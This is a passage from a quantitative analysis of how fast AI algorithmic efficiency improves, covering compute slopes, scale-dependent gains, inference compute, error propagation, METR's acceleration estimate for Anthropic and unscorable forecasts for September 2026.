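The published trend of one doubling every seven months is a log growth of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, or about 14× a year for effective compute. The paper's efficiency gain of 3.5× follows if training compute grew about 3.9× a year. The interval around that gain, 1.9× to 37×, extends much further above it than below because the calculation also varied $\gamma$, which is in the denominator.

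The time horizon measures something people care about, and it doesn't level off at 100%. But the method relies on benchmarks. Whitfill and colleagues inferred the Qwen models' time horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

The time-horizon method also assumes nearly the same shape as the index method. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises by 3.69 for each unit of their index, with an R² of 0.85. This makes a $\gamma$ of 0.454 equivalent to a compute slope of 0.123, close to the suspiciously low Llama 3.1 slope. A slope that low should give a fast rate, and the estimate stays at 3.5× only because the time-horizon trend since 2019 is slow. Ho and colleagues' trend of 0.55 index units a year converts to a log growth of 2.03 in the time horizon instead of 1.19, and using that in the same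 formula gives about 23× a year. So 3.5× is close to the older estimates partly by luck, because the low slope raises the estimate and the slow trend lowers it.

Whitfill and colleagues also tested the straight-line assumption. A single slope explains 91% of the variation within families. This rises to 95% when they replace each model's compute with the least compute that would have reached the same training loss, according to the Chinchilla formula, which corrects for small models trained on more text than is optimal for their size. Letting the line bend raises the figure to 97%, and the best-fitting curve bends downward, meaning diminishing returns.

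This evidence is weak because it comes from only two model families. But if the index curves in the same way, the slope at the capability frontier is lower than the family average, and the efficiency gain is higher than estimated. A frontier slope of 0.14 instead of 0.168 would raise the estimated gain from 6× to about 11× a year.

### Why a tilted line has no single yearly factor

A bend in the line changes the estimate of the efficiency gain. But if new methods make the line steeper, so that they help more at larger scale, there is no single gain to estimate, because its size depends on the amount of compute.

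For example, suppose the old methods have a slope of 0.16 and the new ones 0.20, and both reach a capability of 1.00 with $10^{21}$ FLOP.

| Training compute | Capability, old methods | Capability, new methods | Compute old methods need to match the new | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | $10^{21}$ | 1× |
| $10^{23}$ | 1.74 | 1.92 | $3.2\times10^{23}$ | 3.2× |
| $10^{25}$ | 2.47 | 2.84 | $10^{26}$ | 10× |

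If $k_0$ is the old slope, $k_1$ the new one and $F_\times$ the compute at which the lines cross, the gain for a new model trained with compute $F$ is

$$\left(\frac{F}{F_\times}\right)^{k_1/k_0-1}.$$

The estimated gain also depends on the direction of the comparison. Matching the new model at $10^{25}$ FLOP requires 10 times as much compute with the old methods, while matching the old model at $10^{25}$ FLOP requires only 6.3 times less compute with the new methods.

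If nobody invents anything further and developers only scale up compute for the new methods by 4.5× a year, capability rises by $0.20\times1.50=0.30$ a year. Measured against the old line, effective compute grows by a factor of $e^{0.30/0.16}$, or about 6.6×, a year, which leaves an apparent efficiency gain of 1.46× a year. The gain is exactly 1× when measured against the new line. Both answers are correct, and they differ only in which methods serve as the reference. If compute growth slowed to 2× a year, the gain against the old line would fall to 1.19×, so a forecaster who assumes slower compute growth can't leave the efficiency trend unchanged.

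The same choice arises in real estimates, because the model families used to set $k$ also determine what the efficiency gain is measured against. Ho and colleagues describe the fixed slope as their approach's most crucial shortcoming and did not have enough data to test it. The slopes of their three families show no steepening, but help from the flagship model could have flattened the Llama 3.1 slope, so the comparison can't rule out a tilt.

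### Experiments at different scales

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho gives a reason to take tilt seriously. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, so a gain of 10× a year would make the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, yet the two architectures don't look that different. He thinks better data explains much of the gap, and that methods that help more at larger scales may explain much of the rest.

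The most direct evidence on the second explanation comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which trained small transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes on the same web text, tuned the learning rate separately for each, and fitted a line to the best loss at each level of compute. Excluding the part of the loss that no model can remove, loss falls as $F^{-0.093}$ for the transformer and $F^{-0.067}$ for the LSTM.

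The transformer's advantage therefore grows with compute. In the revised paper, the gain is 7.9× for a transformer trained with roughly $10^{15}$ FLOP and 29× at about $3\times10^{16}$. An earlier version, which Ho discusses, gave 6.3× and 26×. The two exponents imply that the gain grows as $F^{0.39}$, or 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. With compute growing 4.1× a year, the advantage would grow about 1.7× a year without any new invention when measured against an LSTM, but would not grow when measured against an ordinary transformer.

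Most of the later changes to the transformer shifted the curve without changing its slope much. When the researchers reverted four components to their original versions, they got an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. The choice of optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training) also made little difference to the slope.

Only the switch from LSTMs to transformers and the adoption of the Chinchilla rule depend strongly on scale in the study, and together they make up 88% of the paper's logarithmic gain. The Chinchilla rule replaced the 2020 advice of Kaplan and colleagues to put most of any extra compute into larger models. By the paper's formula, the new rule reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.8 at $10^{21}$ FLOP and 7 at $10^{23}$.

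The total depends heavily on extrapolation. The earlier version estimated a total of more than 20,000× at about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and 6,930× for 2012 to 2023 (2.23× a year). The revision lowered the 2012 to 2023 figure to 3,360×. When the researchers made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP at its measured value, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The yearly rate over those eleven years varied much less, from 1.8× to 2.6×.

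Epoch AI's essay raises several objections to the earlier version that largely apply to the revision too. The experiments stop at about $10^{18}$ FLOP, or $10^{17}$ for LSTMs, so reaching $10^{23}$ means extrapolating over at least five orders of magnitude, and the slopes could change over that range. The study also included no experiments on better data or post-training. Ho suspects that the past year's gains came more from data than from scale, since capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

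*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* acknowledges that better tuning of the larger LSTMs could also make their line steeper and shrink the gap. Earlier findings on the slopes conflict. One study found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs on speech data, while another found little difference on language data between transformers and a transformer-LSTM hybrid.

### An equation in which methods need compute

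*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* offers an alternative equation for such gains. Instead of the usual $E=A\cdot F$ for effective compute, it considers the extreme case

$$E=\min(A,F)\cdot F,$$

with $A$ and $F$ in suitable units. As long as $F$ is larger than $A$, this is the usual equation. Once methods get ahead of compute, $E=F^2$, and further improvements in methods achieve nothing until compute catches up.

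An analyst who didn't know this would divide $E$ by $F$ and take the result as the efficiency gain. When methods are ahead, that result equals $F$. With training compute growing 4.5× a year, efficiency would appear to grow 4.5× and effective compute 20×, even if research had stopped. These figures are close to Ho and colleagues' 6× and 26×, so the overall trend doesn't rule out even this extreme case.

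Data from model families are more informative. Within a recent family, doubling the compute would quadruple $E$, so the measured compute slope would be twice as high and compute would explain the whole rise. In Ho and colleagues' families, compute leaves growth of 6× a year unexplained. If the slopes they measured are roughly right, recent progress can't all have come from scaling up old ideas.

The paper says the evidence is conclusive that gains have favored large scales, which seems too strong a claim for experiments on networks of at most 29 million parameters. The paper also suggests that developers may have found methods that work well at scale because they were scaling up. If compute became scarce, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small training runs, so gains would not necessarily keep favoring large scales, even if they have so far.

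### The best attainable score over time

The upper boundaries that Zhang and colleagues estimated provide a test of tilt at realistic scales. They divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025, and checked whether the boundary from one period still held in the next. The boundary barely moved on four benchmarks, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and on these the share of new models below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%.

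That test is loose. Only 2% of models should exceed the boundary, so a two-percentage-point error could mean that twice as many did as expected. The later periods last about three months, and a gain of 6× a year is equivalent to only a 1.6× increase in compute over that time. Many leaderboard entries also share a base model, and a newly fine-tuned version of an old base model can't reflect later improvements in pre-training.

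Stronger evidence comes from a longer comparison, in which Zhang and colleagues evaluated about 2,400 further open models released between April 2024 and March 2026. The boundaries from the leaderboard still held for the best of these models, with the main exceptions in mathematics. So on the other tests, the best open models of early 2026 did little better for their training compute than those of a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with a general efficiency gain of 6× a year, though the index covers many other kinds of task and includes closed models.

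In mathematics, the boundary kept moving, but mainly at the high-compute end, and models with little compute gained almost nothing. This pattern fits a tilt in the boundary, though the evidence comes from only one benchmark.

A separate fit by model size supports the same conclusion. On the mathematics test, the rise in log-odds for each unit of log model size grew from 0.25 to 0.76 over the period. On MMLU-Pro it grew from 0.00 to 0.47, although an early effect of zero is hard to believe and probably reflects thin data. When the slope changes this much, a single factor can fail badly. For the 13-billion-parameter models that went from 3% to 94%, the late slope implies that a new model could be about 3,600 times smaller and still match the old score, while the early slope implies that an old model would have to be some 66 billion times larger to match the new one. Both figures follow from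 the same fitted equation, and neither is realistic.

A constant growth rate is therefore at best an average over tasks with almost no progress and tasks with rapid progress, at the scales at which the sampled models were trained. It will hold in future only if the mix of tasks and the pace of scaling stay about the same.

### Compute spent on answering

Reasoning models add a variable that the equation leaves out altogether. The same trained model can score higher when it has longer to work on each question, although its training compute doesn't change. Suppose the true relationship is

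$$C=k\ln F+h\ln I+b,$$

where $I$ is the compute spent on answering and $h$ is its effect on capability. A fit without $I$ counts any increase in it as better method quality. If $I$ grows by a factor of $g_I$ a year, the estimated yearly efficiency gain is too high by a factor of

$$g_I^{\,h/k}.$$

If, for illustration, $h$ is half as large as $k$ and answering compute grows tenfold in a year, that factor is 3.2, and a true gain of 3× would appear as 9.5×. In Scher's comparison, the newer Qwen model wrote about seven times as many tokens as the older one, which at the same ratio of $h$ to $k$ would inflate its apparent efficiency 2.6-fold.

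Whether to subtract this gain depends on the question. Someone who wants to know what a training run can achieve at any running cost should count it. Extrapolating it is riskier, because that assumes models will keep using more and more compute per answer. The benefit may also run out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a METR study in which AI agents tried to speed up a small training run. Their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while human researchers kept finding improvements.

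Early reasoning models gained the equivalent of roughly 10× more training compute on tests like GPQA and MATH, according to estimates collected in Epoch AI's essay. The jump in the ECI when reasoning models arrived was equivalent to only about 3× more compute, perhaps because many of its benchmarks reward long reasoning less. Ho also thinks reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, which would make it another method whose value depends on scale.

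One remedy is to estimate separate efficiency rates for training and inference. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sketches a model in which training efficiency multiplies training compute and inference efficiency multiplies the compute used to run AI models. To estimate both, an analyst would need each AI model's scores at several amounts of inference compute.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) separates the two differently, modeling base capability and reasoning as components with their own growth curves. Of the three curve types it tries, a sigmoid fits by far the best, and the resulting forecast levels off in the near future while METR's exponential trend keeps rising. This is weak evidence for a plateau, because the comparison uses the same few models that the curves were fitted to, and the equation is designed to level off unless there is another breakthrough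 as large as reasoning. The ECI, which is a different measure, was still rising at about its usual pace in June 2026.

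## Combining the errors and finding which one dominates

The estimate of about 6× a year depends on three numbers: the yearly rise in the capability index ($\Delta C$), the compute slope $k$, and the growth of training compute. If $g$ is the yearly efficiency gain and $G_F$ is the factor by which training compute grows each year,

$$\ln g=\frac{\Delta C}{k}-\ln G_F=\frac{0.55}{0.168}-\ln 4.5=1.77,$$

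which gives $g=5.9$. To find out which input matters most, we can change one at a time and leave the others alone. The table is our own calculation. Most of its ranges come from Ho and colleagues, and the one for training compute comes from Epoch AI.

| Input changed | Range tried | Efficiency gain per year | Width (orders of magnitude) | What the range is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute slope $k$ | 0.20 to 0.12 | 3.5× to 22× | 0.80 | Highest and lowest of three model families |
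| Capability trend | 0.45 to 0.67 units a year | 3.2× to 12× | 0.57 | 95% confidence interval |
| Choice of benchmarks | 0.43 to 0.64 units a year | 2.9× to 10× | 0.54 | Middle 95% of 100 refits |
| Growth in training compute | 6× to 4× a year | 4.4× to 6.6× | 0.18 | 90% interval |
| Score inflation | 0 to 0.06 units a year | 5.9× down to about 4× | 0.16 | Illustration, one direction only |
| Random error in the Llama compute figures | 0 to 9% | 5.9× down to 5.7× | 0.01 | Illustration, one direction only |

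A 10% error in either the slope or the capability trend changes the yearly gain by the same factor, about 1.4, because only their ratio enters the formula. The slope contributes more uncertainty because its standard error is about 14% if we treat the three families as random draws, compared with 10% for the trend. Errors in the growth of training compute matter much less because that growth isn't in an exponent.

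The table probably understates how much more error comes from the slope than from the other sources, because the slope's range is not a confidence interval. Three independent draws all fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time, so their range contains it only 75% of the time. The three families used here all come from Meta, so they are hardly independent. The range for benchmarks isn't a confidence interval either. It measures how much the trend depends on which existing benchmarks go into the index, so it would not reveal a fault they all share.

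The inflation row assumes that the gap of 0.12 units between benchmarks that labs report and those they don't is real and built up over two years. The error in the compute row is tiny because Meta published the details of its training runs, and two ways of calculating the compute of the largest LLaMA 2 model differ by only 9%. Compute varies within a family by about 0.4 orders of magnitude (one standard deviation), so an error of this size barely flattens the line. In a pooled regression with typical compute errors of 0.3 orders of magnitude and a real spread of 0.7, correcting for this flattening would turn an apparent 6× into 3.5×.

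We left out scale dependence. If new methods change the slope itself, there is no single yearly factor for the errors to surround.

### How to combine the errors

Progress is 1.6× a year if the slope, trend and compute growth are all at the ends of their ranges that make it slowest, and 66× a year if they are all at the opposite ends. This range exaggerates the total uncertainty, because all three errors would have to push in the same direction at once.

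If errors are independent, their variances add on the logarithmic scale. In orders of magnitude, the standard errors are about 0.20 for the slope, 0.15 for the trend and 0.05 for compute growth, so

$$\sigma=\sqrt{0.20^2+0.15^2+0.05^2}\approx0.26.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 times this far in each direction, a factor of about 3.2, so it runs from 1.9× to 19× a year. The slope accounts for 63% of the variance, the trend for 32% and compute growth for 4%.

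This rule treats the errors as symmetric on the log scale, which isn't quite right when $k$ is in the denominator. Treating $\Delta C/k$ as log-normal and then subtracting compute growth gives a higher interval, about 2.2× to 23×. Both versions understate the uncertainty in the slope, because three families are too few to estimate its standard error reliably. The usual small-sample correction raises the slope's share to about 90% and makes the interval too wide to be very useful.

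We left the error from benchmark choice out of the sum because it overlaps with the error in the capability trend. Some of the scatter around the trend line comes from models that happened to do well on particular benchmarks, and dropping benchmarks at random picks up some of the same variation. Counting both errors as independent would widen the interval to 1.6–22×, so leaving one out makes little difference.

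Biases need different treatment because they don't average out. An inflation rate of 0.06 units a year lowers both ends of the interval by a factor of 1.4, however many models are in the data. When the size of a bias is uncertain, we shift the central estimate by the bias's expected size and add its variance to the total. If inflation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.12 units a year, the central estimate falls to about 4× and the interval becomes 1.2× to 14×. Nearly all of the change comes from the shift, because the extra variance widens the interval by only 6%.

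Several other biases affect the slope. Using the flagship to improve the smaller Llama 3.1 models would make the estimated gain too high, while the long training of small models and any diminishing returns at the frontier would make it too low. These biases might roughly cancel, but we have no particular reason to expect that, and nobody has measured them well enough to correct for them.

### The dominant error depends on the method

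The calculation above applies to estimates based on model families, where the slope is the largest source of error. Pooled regressions use many more models, so their sampling error is smaller, and the choice of equation contributes the most error instead.

Ho and colleagues got 3.5× a year (2.6× to 4.8×) from a regression without a term for release date and 20× (7× to 40×) from one with it. If the two regressions are equally likely to be right, the difference between them accounts for 87% of the total variance on the log scale, and the uncertainty within each accounts for the rest. Replacing the 3.5× estimate with their other estimate without a date term, 2.7× (1.1× to 6.5×), lowers the 87% to 83%.

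Equal weights give too much weight to the equation without a date, which attributes gains from newer methods to compute. But the other equation's estimate of 20× isn't reliable either, because random errors in the compute figures bias it upward. Errors of a plausible size would turn a true 6× into 20×. The published interval starts at 7×, so it doesn't account for a bias that large.

Both problems are errors in the compute slope $k$, and adding more models to a pooled regression fixes neither. The slope is therefore also the weak point of this method, though for different reasons than in the family method.

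The compute-record method doesn't use a slope, and its results depend on a few unusual models. Scher measured how fast the record for lowest compute fell at twelve capability levels. The level at a score of 45, where the fitted rate is 30,000× a year, accounts for 71% of the variance among the twelve rates on the log scale. In Ho and colleagues' version, two overlapping bands with rates of 400× and 300× account for 60% of the variance among the ten rates.

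Using the median is the best way to limit this problem. Some older scores on the index Scher used are estimates of unclear origin, so he also ran the analysis with only data from July 2024 onward. The median rose only from 16× to 17×, while his weighted average rose from 57× to 71×. But a median can't correct an error that affects most levels, such as a general tendency for underestimated compute figures to set records.

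### Is scarce data the main cause?

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho says the biggest reason for the uncertainty is a lack of high-quality data. He is clearly right about the family and compute-record methods. Three families are too few to estimate an average slope, and a line through three or four record-setting models can have almost any slope.

The pooled regressions are harder to reconcile with his view. One regression's interval ends at 4.8× and the other's starts at 7×. If a small sample were the main problem, the intervals should be wide and overlap. Four times as many models of the same kind would roughly halve both intervals on the log scale, to about 3.0×–4.1× and 12×–28×, making the disagreement clearer.

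The 2024 study supports the same conclusion. Using ten equations instead of one, with the same models and scores, made its interval four times as wide when measured in orders of magnitude.

However, Ho complains about the quality of the data as well as the quantity, and better data would help to choose between equations. Accurate compute figures would remove the bias caused by random errors in the current ones. Records of which small models learned from larger ones would let analysts exclude those small models. More model families with published details, from several developers, would give analysts a slope to check the regressions against.

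Even perfect records of released models would leave a gap, as Ho acknowledges in a footnote. We still wouldn't know what would have happened if OpenAI had scaled GPT-4 up tenfold with the techniques of the time. Labs choose how much compute to use partly based on how good their methods are, and more or cleaner data on those choices wouldn't remove that dependence. So scarce data explains most of the uncertainty only if "data" includes controlled experiments that developers haven't run or haven't published.

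### What the width means for forecasts

Ho's personal interval and Ho and colleagues' headline interval both run from 2× to 50× a year. Over three years, those rates compound to 8× and 125,000×. If training compute also grows 4.5× a year, effective compute rises by a factor of about 730 at the low end and 11 million at the high end.

This assumes that the error is the same every year, as it would be if we had the slope wrong, so its size on the log scale triples over three years. If the true rate instead varied randomly from year to year around a known average, fast and slow years would partly cancel, and the error would grow only by a factor of $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7. Most of the errors discussed here repeat every year.

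How much this uncertainty matters depends on the question. If efficiency grows 2× a year, it takes 6.6 years until a developer can reach a given capability with a hundredth of the compute. At 50× a year, it takes 14 months. (Strictly, this calculation needs a rate of catch-up progress.) These times differ by a factor of less than six, but the efficiency gains after three years differ by a factor of more than 15,000.

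Forecasts of capability itself are less sensitive still. Ho and colleagues extend their trend of 0.55 units a year to a score of about 4.4 in October 2028. They don't need $k$ for this, or any compute data, as long as methods and compute keep contributing as they have. The slope matters only if the growth of training compute changes. Suppose it slows from 4.5× a year to 2×. The index would then rise by

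$$0.55-k\,(\ln4.5-\ln2)=0.55-0.81\,k$$

units a year. That is 0.45 with the lowest of the three family slopes and 0.39 with the highest. If training compute stopped growing altogether, the range would be 0.37 to 0.25.

So the uncertainty in $k$ that moves the efficiency gain from 3.5× to 22× a year moves the capability forecast by only about 15% in the slowdown. A low slope means that progress in methods has been equivalent to a large increase in compute, but also that extra compute adds little capability, and these effects largely offset each other. Forecasters of capabilities should therefore stay on the capability scale if possible. Converting to effective compute and back is harmless if they use the same $k$ both ways, but combining one study's efficiency gain with another's slope can produce large errors.

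### Comparing the trend before and after a date

Some questions about growth don't require the compute slope at all. To find out whether effective compute has started to grow faster, we can compare the capability trend in two periods. The ratio of the logarithmic growth rates is

$$\frac{\Delta C_{\text{after}}/k}{\Delta C_{\text{before}}/k}=\frac{\Delta C_{\text{after}}}{\Delta C_{\text{before}}},$$

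so $k$ cancels, provided it stayed the same. Training compute doesn't appear in the formula either. Score inflation that adds the same number of points each year doesn't cancel exactly, but it makes the ratio too low rather than too high.

The most important recent case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to scores for the company's unreleased models. They used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, the scores of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the ratio of the two rates as 1.9 (95% confidence interval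 1.5 to 2.8).

Converting these trends to effective compute shows what the comparison avoids. The table assumes that Anthropic's version has the same scale as Epoch AI's and uses three estimates of $k$ on that scale, from different data and methods.

| $k$ (points per unit of log compute) | Growth of effective compute per year, before | After | Ratio of log growth rates | Acceleration of methods alone |
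|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 43× | 1,400× | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 5.1 | 19× | 290× | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 6.5 | 10× | 87× | 1.9 | 3.7 |

The yearly growth factor after October 2025 could be 87× or 1,400×, but the ratio is 1.9 in every row. Growth of 1,400× a year is hard to believe, which is some reason to doubt the lowest slope. For the last column, we assume that training compute grew 4.5× a year throughout, so that better methods caused the whole acceleration. The values in that column vary because subtracting the contribution of compute makes the result depend on $k$.

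Working out the cause of the acceleration also requires compute data, which METR had. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident faster growth in training compute is not the cause. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The comparison doesn't depend on the slope, but it still depends on the other choices. Different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and 1.1 is close to no acceleration. The confidence interval doesn't go below 1.5, so here too the choice of specification adds uncertainty that the interval leaves out. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. That figure is closer to the truth if Anthropic was behind the frontier in 2025 and has since caught up, but it is too low if other companies tuned their earlier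 models more heavily to these benchmarks. Overall, METR judges that the pace on well-specified tasks has doubled, but it would not be surprised by 1.3× or 3×.

With a year of data, it is also hard to tell a faster pace from a single jump. Globaia cites writers at the publication Scheme who argue that a one-time jump fits METR's findings as well as a self-reinforcing speedup does. The difference matters a lot when extrapolating the new pace.

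Earlier comparisons have the same strengths and weaknesses. The ECI began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by only 40%, in October of that year. On the three measures that accelerated in its later analysis, Epoch AI found that the trend for reasoning models was roughly two to three times as fast as the trend for other models. The ratio clearly depends on what the benchmarks measure, though not on $k$.

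Random noise can also look like a change of pace. In simulations with moderate noise, Ho and colleagues could detect a real doubling of the pace within two to three months. But their method also reported an acceleration in 14% to 54% of the simulations that contained none, depending on the noise and the length of the data. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. METR's finding is stronger than a break in a trend line alone would be, because it also draws on interviews and internal data.

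### The forecasts for September 2026

A forecast with a deadline could have tested the fast estimates of catch-up progress. In December 2025, Scher predicted the least training compute any model would use to reach 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by 29 September 2026. Shah responded with his own forecast.

| Forecaster | Central forecast (FLOP) | 80% interval (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
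| Scher | $1.9\times10^{23}$ | $1.9\times10^{22}$ to $1.9\times10^{24}$ |
| Shah | $3\times10^{23}$ | $6\times10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ |

The deadline has passed, but nobody can score these forecasts as written. Both refer to version 3.0 of the index, which Artificial Analysis replaced within weeks, so a score of 65 now means something different. When version 4.0 launched, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the best models scored about 50, compared with 73 on the previous version.

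The tests kept changing after that. The version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists several updates in September 2026 alone. By the end of that month, the company had removed or replaced seven of the ten original benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond and AIME 2025. It had also changed the grading or version of the other three.

A literal reading would therefore be misleading. When Artificial Analysis (2026) announced version 4.1.1 on 6 August, less than eight weeks before the deadline, the top model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, and no model of any size had reached 65 on the version then in use. Scores were this low because the tests had become harder. They do not show how cheaply a developer could match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the older model that Scher had used as his starting point.

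To settle the question, someone would have to run the version 3.0 tests on efficient models released before the deadline. An easier substitute would be the ECI, which places old and new models on one scale. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scores 145.0 on it, so we would look for the model released by 29 September that reached 145 with the least training compute. This would be a slightly different forecast because the ECI uses a different mix of benchmarks, and the answer would depend on compute estimates for small models that may have been trained with the help of larger ones.

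Even with an unchanged index, we would probably have learned little from the result about who was right. The two central forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6, and a compute estimate in Epoch AI's most reliable category can be off by a factor of 3. Shah's interval also lies entirely inside Scher's. If both forecasts are roughly log-normal, an outcome exactly at Shah's central value would favor his forecast by less than 2 to 1. An outcome at the bottom of Scher's interval, a 200-fold reduction from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, would favor Scher's by about 6 to 1.

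We could have learned more about the older estimates from the forecasts. At 3× a year, the $3.8\times10^{24}$ FLOP that DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp needed would have fallen to about $1.3\times10^{24}$, which is outside Shah's interval and near the top of Scher's. At 6× a year, it would have fallen to $6\times10^{23}$, well inside both intervals.
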